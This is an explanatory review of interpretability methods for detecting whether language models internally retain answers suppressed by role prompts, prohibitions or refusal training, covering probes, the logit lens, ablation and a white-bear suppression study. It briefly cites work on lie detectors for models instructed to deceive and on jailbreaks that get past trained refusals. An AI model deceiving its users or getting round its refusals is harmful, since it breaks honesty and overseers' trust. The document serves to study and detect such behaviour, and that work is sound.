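# Do language models keep internal traces of behaviour that instructions or refusals suppress?

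## How instructions change a model's behaviour, and how its activations are read

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a vast body of writing and then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. The people who deploy it add instructions, such as to play a role, avoid a subject or keep something confidential. Any of these instructions can stop a behaviour from appearing in the output. To study whether they also remove whatever inside the model would have produced the behaviour, researchers examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer while processing text. They look for a trace, which is something in the activations that still indicates what the model would have done without the instruction.

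*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. An ordinary chat model says that the Earth is round, but when the same question follows the sentence "You are a staunch flat-earther.", it says that the Earth is flat. The correct answer is the default behaviour, meaning what the model does with the same input when nothing interferes, and the flat-earther sentence is the override. To check that a default existed, von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers to every question under the plain prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and discarded the questions that the assistant got wrong.

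### From tokens to the next word

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, the token's embedding. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer this list is the starting value of the token's residual stream: a running total to which every layer adds. Llama 3.1 70B, a mid-sized open model, has 80 layers. Each layer makes two additions. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP works on each token's numbers separately. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, write the step from layer $l-1$ to layer $l$ as

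$$\hat r^{\,l-1} = r^{\,l-1} + \text{Attention}(r^{\,l-1}), \qquad r^{\,l} = \hat r^{\,l-1} + \text{MLP}(\hat r^{\,l-1}).$$

The word "Earth" has the same embedding whether or not the sentence assigning the flat-earther role comes before it. Attention carries information from that sentence to the tokens of the question and the answer, which changes their activations.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so earlier results tend to remain in it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. This is the basic reason to think that a correct answer could survive inside a model that is giving a false one. Survival isn't guaranteed, though, as the paper also reports hints that some components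 clear out old information by adding the negative of what is already there.

After the last layer $L$, a final matrix $U$, the unembedding, turns the residual stream into one score (a logit) per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(U^\top r^{L}).$$

Softmax raises $e$ to each score and divides each result by their sum. If "Yes" scores 4, "No" scores 1 and all other tokens score low enough to ignore, "Yes" gets a probability of about 95%. If the role sentence swaps the two scores, "Yes" falls to about 5%, and a reader of the output will see it only about one time in 20. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again.

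### Where defaults come from, and what overrides them

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, teaches the model to predict the next token across a huge collection of documents. Because those documents have every sort of author, the resulting base model can continue a physics textbook or a flat-earth forum equally well, matching the views of each, and it has no settled answer about the shape of the Earth. Instruction tuning then trains it on example conversations and rewards the answers that people prefer. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes this as teaching the model to play one character, the Assistant, out of the many that pretraining made available.

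Developers intend instructions to override some of a model's default behaviours. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets out hard rules that no user or developer can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. Truthfulness is one of these defaults, though only an explicit instruction is supposed to override it. OpenAI notes that its models don't yet fully match this intended behaviour.

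Instruction tuning can also override a model's default behaviour. When it teaches a model to refuse, deleting a sentence from the prompt won't bring the default back. Researchers then have to compare the refusing model with the base model, or with the same model under a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the refusal. Shrivastava and Holtzman make both comparisons.

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat template converts the messages into this sequence, usually adding control tokens to mark who is speaking. In the flat-earther case, the sequence consists of a marker that opens the system turn, the role sentence, a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn, from which the model continues. The role sentence is earlier text in the sequence, and it affects the reply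 because the model trained on conversations in which such text governed the replies.

A chat template can change a model's default behaviour even when it contains no instruction. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight small instruction-tuned models questions about themselves, with and without their templates. Disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" appeared in 53% of replies with the template and 36% without it, while claims to feel or wonder rose from 1% with the template to 15% without it. The weights, the numbers set by training, were the same in both conditions, so the template caused the difference. Base models gave disclaimers in 12% of replies. The test used only ten questions about the models themselves, each repeated ten times per model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other questions, but the direction was the same in all eight models.

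The system prompt, the text that a developer places before the user's first message, is the most common override. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured its effect on activations in 17 models. They ran the same questions with and without a system prompt, scored the similarity of the activations at each layer from 0 to 1, and counted a layer as changed if its score fell below 0.95. In the 14 models of up to 14 billion parameters, persona prompts changed 50% of the layers on average, and format instructions changed 45%. Safety instructions changed 7%, hardly more than the 5% for near-empty prompts, although a simple classifier could identify the category of prompt from the activations at any layer.

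Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply. Their evidence for this is weakened by their use of general questions about facts, reasoning and writing, to which an instruction to refuse dangerous requests was probably barely relevant. A prompt that lifted all restrictions produced almost the same pattern across layers, as expected if neither kind of prompt mattered for these questions. The persona figure is stronger evidence, because a persona affects the answer to nearly any question. It suggests that a role like the flat-earther's changes the computation well before the final layers.

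A persuasive conversation can also override a model's default behaviour without any instruction. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 said the Earth was flat during such a conversation, then described horizons as boundaries rather than curves. In cases like this, removing any single sentence from the conversation would not restore the default.

An agent is a model that acts in a loop, calling tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Its scaffold, as defined in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), covers the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the rules for parsing the model's replies and whatever carries over in memory between steps. A scaffold might repeat the flat-earther sentence at every step or let it drop out of the history. It can also suppress a behaviour outside the model. The evaluation organisation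 METR compares several designs in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). In the simplest, the model takes an action, receives the result and repeats. In a more elaborate one, parallel copies of the model propose actions, other copies rate them, and the scaffold executes only the highest-rated action. The scaffold never executes the rejected proposals, but the full log records them as ordinary text, so a reader can find them without examining activations.

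### Linear probes and AUROC

To study behaviour that never appears in a model's output text, researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from activations. They run many inputs through the model, save the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, label each saved vector, and fit the probe on part of the data, keeping the rest for testing.

If the property is a number, the probe can be a ridge regression. Stack the $n$ saved vectors, each of length $d$, as the rows of a matrix $A$, and put the $n$ target values in a vector $y$. The weights are then

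$$\hat w = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top y,$$

and the prediction for a new activation $r$ is $r^\top \hat w$. The constant $\lambda$ penalises large weights. Something like it is necessary because $d$ runs to thousands and is often larger than $n$. With more columns than rows, an unpenalised regression can generally fit any targets whatever, random ones included. For the same reason, a probe's performance on its own training data means next to nothing.

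For a yes-or-no property the standard choice is logistic regression:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top r + b)}}.$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is high for examples with the property and low for the others. In the running example, the property could be that an answer about the Earth agrees with the assistant's default.

Both forms are linear, meaning they only weight and add up the numbers in $r$. Shrivastava and Holtzman justify this restriction on the grounds that a simple probe is less likely to compute the answer itself and more likely to read information already explicit in the activations, though simplicity doesn't guarantee this. A property that a probe can recover is called decodable, but the model may never use it. The probe may also have found a confounder, which is another property that accompanied the target in training. If every false answer in the data follows a role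 prompt and every true one follows a plain prompt, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the role prompt.

Most studies report a classifier's success as AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives four true answers scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and three false answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The true answer scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs of one true and one false answer; the exceptions are 0.6 and 0.4, which are both below 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 10/12, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the groups well but gives the false answers higher scores. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high value doesn't show where to set the threshold for an alarm, or whether a threshold that worked on one set of conversations will work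 on the next.

### Concept vectors, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders

A concept vector needs no fitting. Researchers average the activations of examples that show a concept, average those of examples that don't, and subtract:

$$v = \bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}.$$

How far a new activation points along $v$ then serves as a score for the concept. Maczan obtained a disclaimer direction this way, from replies with and without disclaimers. On a larger scale, Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles, generated 1,200 responses per role, and averaged each role's activations into one vector. They then subtracted the mean of these vectors from the default Assistant's average activation. A model's position along the resulting direction measures how close it is to its default character.

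The weakness is that subtraction keeps everything that differs between the two groups. Subtracting the activations for plain replies from those for flat-earther replies would give a vector that reflects both the false claim about the Earth and the combative tone that goes with "staunch".

The logit lens starts from the other end, with the model's own vocabulary. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced it in 2020. It takes the residual stream at a middle layer and treats it as though it were the last, as in the formula that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) builds on:

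$$\text{softmax}(U^\top\, \text{LN}(r^{\,l})).$$

LN, which the simpler formula above left out, is the rescaling the model applies before its final step. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the prediction the model would make if no later layer added anything. If the lens showed "Yes" as the top prediction at layer 40 of the flat-earther run and "No" at layer 80, that would suggest that the later layers had replaced a correct answer with a false one.

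Logit lens readings can be wrong. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in one model the logit lens systematically favoured some words over others until the very last layers, and that on several other models it struggled to produce sensible predictions. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned adjustment at each layer, but it still shows only a prediction of the next token. Elhage and colleagues found that the unembedding mostly interacts with a fairly small share of the residual stream's dimensions, so much of the stream could hold information that the logit lens misses. Failing to find a suppressed behaviour with these lenses is therefore weak evidence that the activations hold no trace of it.

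A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts that nobody specified in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions, called features:

$$r \approx b + \sum_f a_f\, d_f,$$

where $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $b$ is a constant vector, and nearly all the strengths $a_f$ are zero for any given token. People, or another language model, then label a feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest. Many features are active almost everywhere and reveal little. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, deal with these by multiplying a feature's average strength on the chosen tokens by the logarithm of one over its overall frequency. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand gets a factor of 6.9, and one that is active on half of all tokens gets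 0.7. The labels remain interpretations, and a concept without a feature of its own in the dictionary is easy to miss.

### Steering and ablation as tests of cause

All of these tools find correlations. To learn whether the model uses what they find, researchers change the activations while the model is running and watch the output. Steering adds a multiple of a concept vector, replacing $r$ with $r + \alpha v$. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the vector:

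$$r \leftarrow r - (u^\top r)\,u, \qquad u = v / \lVert v \rVert.$$

If adding the vector produces a behaviour, the direction can cause it. If ablation removes the behaviour, the behaviour depended on that direction, or at least on something the ablation disturbed. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a related method, activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another prompt. For example, one could copy activations from the plain run into the flat-earther run and see whether the answer changes back to "round".

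The size of the change is a recurring problem in experiments that replace activations, because a large enough change alters any model's output. Usama and Chang took the five layers that a system prompt had changed most and replaced their activations with those from a run without the prompt. They then did the same with the five layers it had changed least. The first replacement shifted the output more in 16 of 17 models. But it also changed the activations more, so some of that difference would appear whatever the layers were doing.

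In Maczan's tests across three models, adding twice the disclaimer vector raised the share of replies with disclaimers from 54% to 77%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 40%. At three times the vector, 15% of the output was broken text, and at six times all of it was. A random vector of the same length, used to control for size, had little effect in Llama and Gemma. In Qwen 2.5 7B, however, it cut disclaimers by 25 percentage points, more than the 10 points from subtracting the disclaimer vector. For Qwen, only the 30-point increase from adding the disclaimer vector is therefore good evidence that the vector controls disclaimers.

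## What counts as a trace of a suppressed disposition

One can write a language model's behaviour as a distribution $p(y \mid x, c)$, where $x$ is the question, $c$ is the surrounding context and $y$ is an output. Let $c_0$ be the plain context and $c_1$ the context that contains the override. The default answer is the likeliest output in the plain context:

$$y^*(x) = \arg\max_y \; p(y \mid x, c_0).$$

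The override suppresses $y^*$ if $p(y^* \mid x, c_0)$ is high and $p(y^* \mid x, c_1)$ is low. In the flat-earther case, $x$ is the question of whether the Earth is round, $c_0$ is the helpful-assistant prompt, $c_1$ is the role sentence and $y^*$ is "Yes". For longer replies, $y$ can stand for a class of outputs, such as every reply that affirms a round Earth. If the override is training rather than text, the comparison is between two sets of weights instead of two contexts.

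Let $r(x, c_1)$ be the activations under the override. Something in $r(x, c_1)$ counts as a trace of $y^*$ only if it indicates $y^*(x)$ across many questions. For a single question, $y^*$ is a constant, so a probe that ignores the activations and always returns "Yes" would be correct on the Earth question. Researchers therefore need questions with different default answers, and a rule that predicts $y^*$ correctly on questions it was not trained on.

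Even a rule that passes this test leaves many explanations possible. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper on disposition in language models, points out that outputs under sampled conditions don't uniquely identify the dispositions that produced them. Activations have a similar problem, because a probe could predict the default answer from quite different internal states.

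### Four things that could pass for a trace

The candidates are stored knowledge, a mention, an overridden answer and a live push.

Stored knowledge is the weakest kind of trace. The flat-earther prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so they still contain whatever lets it answer "Yes" in the plain context, and the activations contain at least the question. Someone could work out $y^*$ from these even if the model got "No" directly from the role sentence, without ever computing the correct answer.

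A mention arises when the instruction names the thing it forbids. After the prompt "Never say that the Earth is round", a concept vector for roundness will probably score high because the model has just processed the word "round". An easy test for this is to forbid a claim that the model wouldn't make by default. A vector for cubes would score high after "Never say that the Earth is a cube", even though no ordinary model is disposed to say that. The flat-earther sentence partly avoids this problem because it doesn't contain the word "round", but text about flat-earthers often discusses the round Earth.

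An answer is overridden when the model computes it in its middle layers and later layers replace it. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports this pattern in Llama 3.2 1B, a small 16-layer model, on classification prompts that begin with labelled examples. At layers 9 to 11, the logit lens showed the correct answer about 100% of the time, both when the example labels overrode the meaning of the text and in the control condition. By layer 14, this fell to 0% with the overriding labels and 49% in the control condition. The control result suggests that part of the drop comes from the lens or from ordinary late processing. Patching five layers recovered 89% of the gap between the conditions. Because patching brings in activations from the other run, it shows where the two runs diverge but can't by itself show that the overridden run still held the correct answer.

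*Overthinking the Truth* (2023) provides more direct evidence, since its intervention only removes part of the model's computation. Its prompts contained incorrect worked examples, which lowered the model's accuracy. Zeroing the attention heads (the parallel units that make up each attention step) in the late layers restored nearly as much accuracy as removing those layers entirely. No other run supplied the correct answers, so the earlier layers must have contained much of what was needed to produce them.

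A live push still affects the output. In the flat-earther example from the previous section, "Yes" kept a probability of about 5%. That alone doesn't show a push, because softmax gives every token some probability. There is a push if some component raises "Yes" relative to "No", so that removing it makes "Yes" even less likely. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) found such components in GPT-2 small, using prompts in which a false statement in the context competed with a fact the model had learned. The model gave the fact only 4.13% of the time, and disabling two attention heads reduced this to 0.65%. The heads mostly lowered the score of the false word and did little to raise the score of the true one, so a search for components that directly promote the default answer would miss some live pushes. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) replicated the GPT-2 small findings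 and reported similarly specialised heads in the larger Pythia 6.9B.

More than one of these can be true in the same run. For example, a prohibition can mention the default answer while the model also computes it. After that answer is overridden, the model may or may not still be biased towards it.

### Why "the information is there" is trivial

A model computes its activations from its input by a fixed rule. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and no computation on $X$ can increase it. With the override held fixed,

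$$I(Y^*; R) \le I(Y^*; X),$$

where $X$, $R$ and $Y^*$ are the question, the activations and the default answer, treated as random variables. The activations can't contain more about the default than the question does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved a stronger result about sentences and their grammar. If every sentence produces its own distinct activations, the two sides are equal, so one knows in advance that the activations contain exactly as much about the grammar as the sentence does.

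Different prompts normally give different activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that for transformers with standard random initialisation and training, this holds at the last token with probability one. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same activation. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations at all positions. It works from left to right, trying vocabulary items after the tokens already recovered until one reproduces the next saved activation.

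This means we can decode the default answer from any flat-earther run. We can recover the prompt from the activations, delete the role sentence, run the model again and read off "Yes". This method works perfectly however much the role has changed the model's computation, so its success can't count as finding a trace. A large neural network trained as a probe might do something similar but cruder, by reading the question from the activations and learning the answers itself.

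Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, because it gives the best estimate of mutual information. This is bad advice for suppressed dispositions, because the most accurate "probe" is a copy of the model run without the role sentence. Pimentel and colleagues also acknowledged that researchers might care how easy information is to extract, and called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

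Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had offered one a few months earlier. An encrypted message has all the information of the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Their measure therefore depends on a chosen family $\mathcal V$ of predictors, such as all linear classifiers:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y^*) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y^*) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y^* \mid R).$$

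Here $H_{\mathcal V}(Y^* \mid R)$ is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the family can achieve when given $R$, where the penalty is $-\log$ of the probability it assigned to the right answer. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y^*)$ is the lowest average penalty without $R$. Unlike mutual information, the difference between the two can grow through computation, just as decryption makes a message usable. If a linear probe fails on the embeddings of the flat-earther question but succeeds at layer 40, the layers in between have carried out some of the computation needed to answer it, despite the role.

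### Baselines and control tasks

An invented example shows what a careful study has to rule out. Researchers collect 2,000 questions about the Earth and sky, each with four possible answers. The model answers them all correctly by default, but always picks a false option when told to play a flat-earther. The researchers train a linear probe on half of the flat-earther runs to predict the model's default answer from the activations just before the reply. The probe predicts the default answer correctly in 80% of the remaining runs.

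The 25% accuracy expected from random guessing is too low a baseline, because eliminating the model's false answer and guessing among the other three options would be right 33% of the time. With yes-or-no questions, eliminating the false answer would always reveal the default answer. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, encountered this kind of reconstruction by elimination when decoding actions that a model hadn't chosen.

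Next comes a text-only baseline, a classifier that sees the question, the options and the model's reply but no activations. Say it reaches 60%, perhaps because the true options tend to be more technical. To measure what the activations add, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on the baseline features $B$ alone and another on $B$ together with the activations, and take the difference:

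$$\text{Perf}([B; r]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0]).$$

If the combined probe reaches 83%, the activations contribute 23 points beyond the 60% that the text alone achieves. Subtracting that 60% from the 80% that the activations alone achieve would give only 20 points, because it counts against the activations any information they lack that the text already provides. The difference between the two methods can matter a good deal. In RoBERTa, an older language model, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that only the part already available from the individual words was fading, and that the part that depended on context persisted into much deeper layers.

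Text baselines can also perform nearly as well as probes. *Why2Speak* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would intervene or abstain. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes were only modestly better than a simple classifier that weighted the words of the prompt. After the reasoning, they were substantially better. Without the baseline, readers could have taken the early probe scores as evidence that the model had already decided.

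A control task checks how much a probe can learn without relying on what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned a random part of speech to every word in the vocabulary, so that "run" might always count as an adjective. The model can't have represented these labels, so a probe can only memorise them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The second probe's slightly higher accuracy is therefore very little evidence about the model.

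In the invented study, the researchers could sort the questions into 40 subjects, such as tides and eclipses, and randomly pick one option to count as correct for each subject. If the linear probe scores 80% on the real defaults and 45% on these random labels, its selectivity is 35 points. If a larger network scores 82% and 78%, its selectivity is only 4 points, and its 82% is much weaker evidence of a trace than the linear probe's 80%.

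Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising is part of knowing a language. The objection has some force if the aim is to measure everything the activations contain, but the aim here is to learn how much of the work the model itself has done under the override. That is harder to tell with a probe that can easily memorise.

The random labels must also be designed to control for the shortcut that the data make available. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when patched into a run without reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. Random labels for each word would not have controlled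 for this, so one of the paper's controls shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes still outperformed that control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Decodable information and information the model uses

A probe that passes all these checks may still have found something that plays no part in the model's behaviour. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one dataset every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from a network trained on that dataset with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equal amount of mixed data. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word embeddings that the networks started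 with. In the simplest network, replacing these with random embeddings cut the probe's accuracy from 84% to 60%, where guessing gives 50%. A modern language model carries over far more from pretraining, so its activations probably contain plenty of information that a given task doesn't need.

The direct check is to remove the information and see whether behaviour changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this to BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

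| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before removal | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect phrase starts quite well, yet BERT predicted words just as accurately after that information was removed. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. The method works poorly for fine-grained parts of speech, because removing them meant deleting 585 directions, and deleting 585 random directions also ruined BERT's predictions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) recommends two newer, more precise removal methods. Elazar and colleagues removed the information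 just before BERT's output step, and they suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier.

Removal needs one more step when the suspected trace is an overridden answer. If later layers already discard the correct answer, deleting it from the middle layers won't change the output, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that it was never there in any useful form. They should repeat the removal with the override disabled in the late layers. The invented study might then find these average probabilities for the default answer:

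| | Nothing removed | Probe's directions removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override intact | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Override disabled in late layers | 70% | 25% | 66% |

The top row shows no evidence of an active push along the probe's directions. A middle figure of 2% in that row would have been evidence of one. The bottom row is good evidence for an overridden answer, because disabling the override brings back the default answer, and this effect depends largely on what the probe was reading.

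Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, removed internal features from Gemma 2 9B while it was under instructions to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the 100 features that a truth probe relied on most and the 100 that the model's True-or-False answer was most sensitive to. Only 12 features appeared on both lists. Removing shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

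However, the flips didn't raise accuracy under the deceptive prompt, which started at 40%. Across 800 statements, 86 answers changed from True to False and only 4 from False to True. Tiwari and colleagues had found features that the model uses, but removing them mostly pushed it towards "False". To show that a model is suppressing a particular answer, an intervention has to restore the right answer to each question.

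### Masked and finkish dispositions

Philosophers face a related problem in defining dispositions such as fragility. On the simplest analysis, a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the standard counterexamples. In one, a glass packed in protective material wouldn't break if struck, yet it seems as fragile as ever. The packing masks the disposition by blocking the process that leads from striking to breaking.

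*Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) describes a different way a disposition can fail to show. A sorcerer watches over a fragile glass, ready to cast a spell that toughens it the instant anything hits it. The glass is fragile until then, but it would lose its fragility when struck, and Lewis calls such a disposition finkish. Packing a glass leaves in place the causal basis of its fragility, which is Lewis's term for the property that would join with the blow to cause the breaking, whereas the sorcerer's spell removes that property before the glass can break.

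Whether a role instruction masks a language model's disposition or makes it finkish depends on what we take the disposition's basis to be. The more useful candidate is the internal state that, without the role instruction, leads from the question to "Yes". The disposition is masked if this state still forms under the role and something later blocks it. It is finkish if the role changes the computation so early that the state never forms. If we take the weights as the basis instead, every prompt only masks the disposition, since deleting the role sentence always brings the default back. But this only restates that the model has stored knowledge.

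The parallel isn't exact, because the blow itself makes Lewis's glass lose its fragility, whereas the role sentence arrives before the question. A trained refusal is a closer match, since the harmful question can itself trigger the change that prevents an answer. Training that erases the knowledge altogether would be an ordinary loss of a disposition, neither masking nor finkish, like Lewis's example of glass-blowers who anneal a new joint to make it less fragile.

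Some philosophers deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck, and say it is disposed only to break when struck without the packing. One could likewise say that the flat-earther model is disposed to call the Earth round only without the role sentence. Lewis replies in the sorcerer's case that exact duplicates must share their dispositions, and an unprotected duplicate of the glass is plainly fragile. Two copies of a model with different prompts have the same weights but different activations, so whether they are duplicates depends on which of these one counts. Experiments can't settle that, but they can establish whether the state leading to "Yes" forms under the role, which is what matters for reading it from activations.

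If a probe trained on plain runs fails on flat-earther runs, the state may be gone, as in a finkish case, or the information may have moved. *Representations in Motion* (2026) reports that the direction in activation space that separates true from false statements tends to rotate when a prompt tells the model to lie. Lewis allows for a similar case, in which a glass loses one basis for fragility when struck and gains another. Before concluding that the state is gone, researchers should train a new probe on runs with the override and test it with the same controls.

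Researchers can also try to release the default by disabling the override, as long as they do so at a late enough layer. Blocking attention to the role sentence from the first layer amounts to running the plain prompt, so "Yes" would return in both masked and finkish cases. If the block starts after the layers where the answer normally forms, "Yes" should return only if the role had left it intact up to that point. If "Yes" does not return, the result is less informative, because the role may already have altered the question's tokens in other ways.

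Steering raises the opposite worry, that it could produce behaviour the model had no disposition towards. In an example from the philosophical literature, a styrofoam dish isn't fragile but would break if struck, because someone who hates styrofoam would hear the sound and tear it apart. Similarly, adding a vector that makes the model say "Yes" could mimic a released default. A clear sign of this would be that the model now says "Yes" to everything, including questions whose default is "No".

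*The Neutral Mask* (2026) concludes that alignment training masked a partisan disposition in Llama 3.1 8B. On this account, training taught the model not to use its partisan directions under normal conditions but left those directions in place. Part of the evidence is text the model produced under steering. The surviving directions are consistent with masking, but a model also needs some representation of partisanship to understand partisan text. Steering with such a direction could produce slanted writing even if the model had no partisan default.

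## Words and topics a model is told to avoid

The simplest override is a prohibition such as "do not mention white bears". Because the prohibition names the bears, the model's activations will inevitably contain some trace of them. The useful questions are where the trace appears, how long it lasts, and whether it is stronger than merely mentioning bears would produce.

In 1987 Daniel Wegner and colleagues reported that telling people not to think about a white bear can make the thought more prominent. Researchers have since looked for the same effect in language models, and their results seem to conflict. In some experiments a forbidden concept is nearly as visible in the model's activations as a requested one, and in others it almost disappears.

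### The white bear study

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, chose 17 concepts, including weapons, self-harm, fraud and the white bear. They wrote 136 requests, each setting a scene for one of the concepts, and made five versions of each request, for a total of 680 prompts.

| Condition | Text added to "Describe an arctic environment." |
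|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing |
| Mentioned | "Include white bear in the description." |
| Suppressed | "Do not mention white bear." |
| Indirectly suppressed | A ban on mentioning or alluding to a large white arctic mammal |
| Unrelated prohibition | "Do not mention flowers." |

The researchers trained a logistic-regression probe for each concept at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences that contained the concept and matched sentences that didn't. For example, they paired a sentence about a white bear walking across a frozen landscape with one about a seal resting on a frozen shore. Some negative examples were deliberately close to the concept, such as one about an unnamed arctic predator near the shoreline. On held-out examples, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.92 using the mean of all the tokens' activations, and 0.86 using only the last token's.

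The probe's score $f$ runs from 0 to 1, and the main measure is how much a prohibition raises it above the absent condition:

$$\Delta = f(r_{\text{suppressed}}) - f(r_{\text{absent}}).$$

Ramnauth and Scassellati read the activations in three ways. These are the average scores in Llama at the layer where each way gave the largest $\Delta$:

| Tokens read | Layer | Absent | Suppressed | Mentioned |
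|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens associated with the concept | 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Mean of all tokens | 1 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Last token | 3 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

In most layers, the mentioned condition scored highest, the suppressed condition somewhat lower and the absent condition far below both. At layer 12, for example, the scores on the concept's tokens were 0.90, 0.83 and 0.14. Ramnauth and Scassellati found the same order when they tested Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, two open models of similar size, with the indirect prohibition. Averaged over layers, the three scores were 0.55, 0.46 and 0.09 in Mistral and 0.71, 0.54 and 0.13 in Gemma.

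This falls short of the human effect as Ramnauth and Scassellati define it, because the forbidden concept didn't consistently score higher than the requested one. It scored higher at a few early layers, most clearly in the last row of the table, where it scored 0.67 and the requested concept scored 0.37. Word order could explain that row. The suppressed prompt ends with "white bear", while the mentioned prompt ends with "in the description", and at layer 3 a token's activations still depend heavily on the token itself and its neighbours. In deeper layers the last-token score for the forbidden concept fell, while the score for the requested concept stayed high.

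### How much of the score comes from the prompt's own words

Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that a model can suppress a concept in its output while keeping it in its internal representations. Their layer-by-layer scores suggest a less interesting explanation, that much of the signal comes from the concept's tokens being in the input. The study reports 33 layers for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32, so the study's layer 0 is almost certainly the embeddings, before attention has moved any information between tokens. At that layer, the concept's tokens already scored 0.802 in both the suppressed and the mentioned conditions, against 0.219 in the absent condition. That gap of 0.583 is nearly three quarters of the largest gap at any layer.

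In the later layers, the instruction itself reduces the score slightly. The suppressed score was 0.067 below the mentioned score at layer 8, 0.074 below at layer 12 and 0.024 below at the last layer.

Averaging over all tokens doesn't avoid the problem, because the average includes the prompt. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens name the concept, the pooled activation is

$$\bar r = \frac{k}{n}\,\bar r_{\text{name}} + \left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)\bar r_{\text{rest}}.$$

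Before the final squashing to between 0 and 1, a linear probe's score is the same weighted average of its scores on the two groups. The tokens that name the concept can therefore raise the score even if no other token carries any sign of it.

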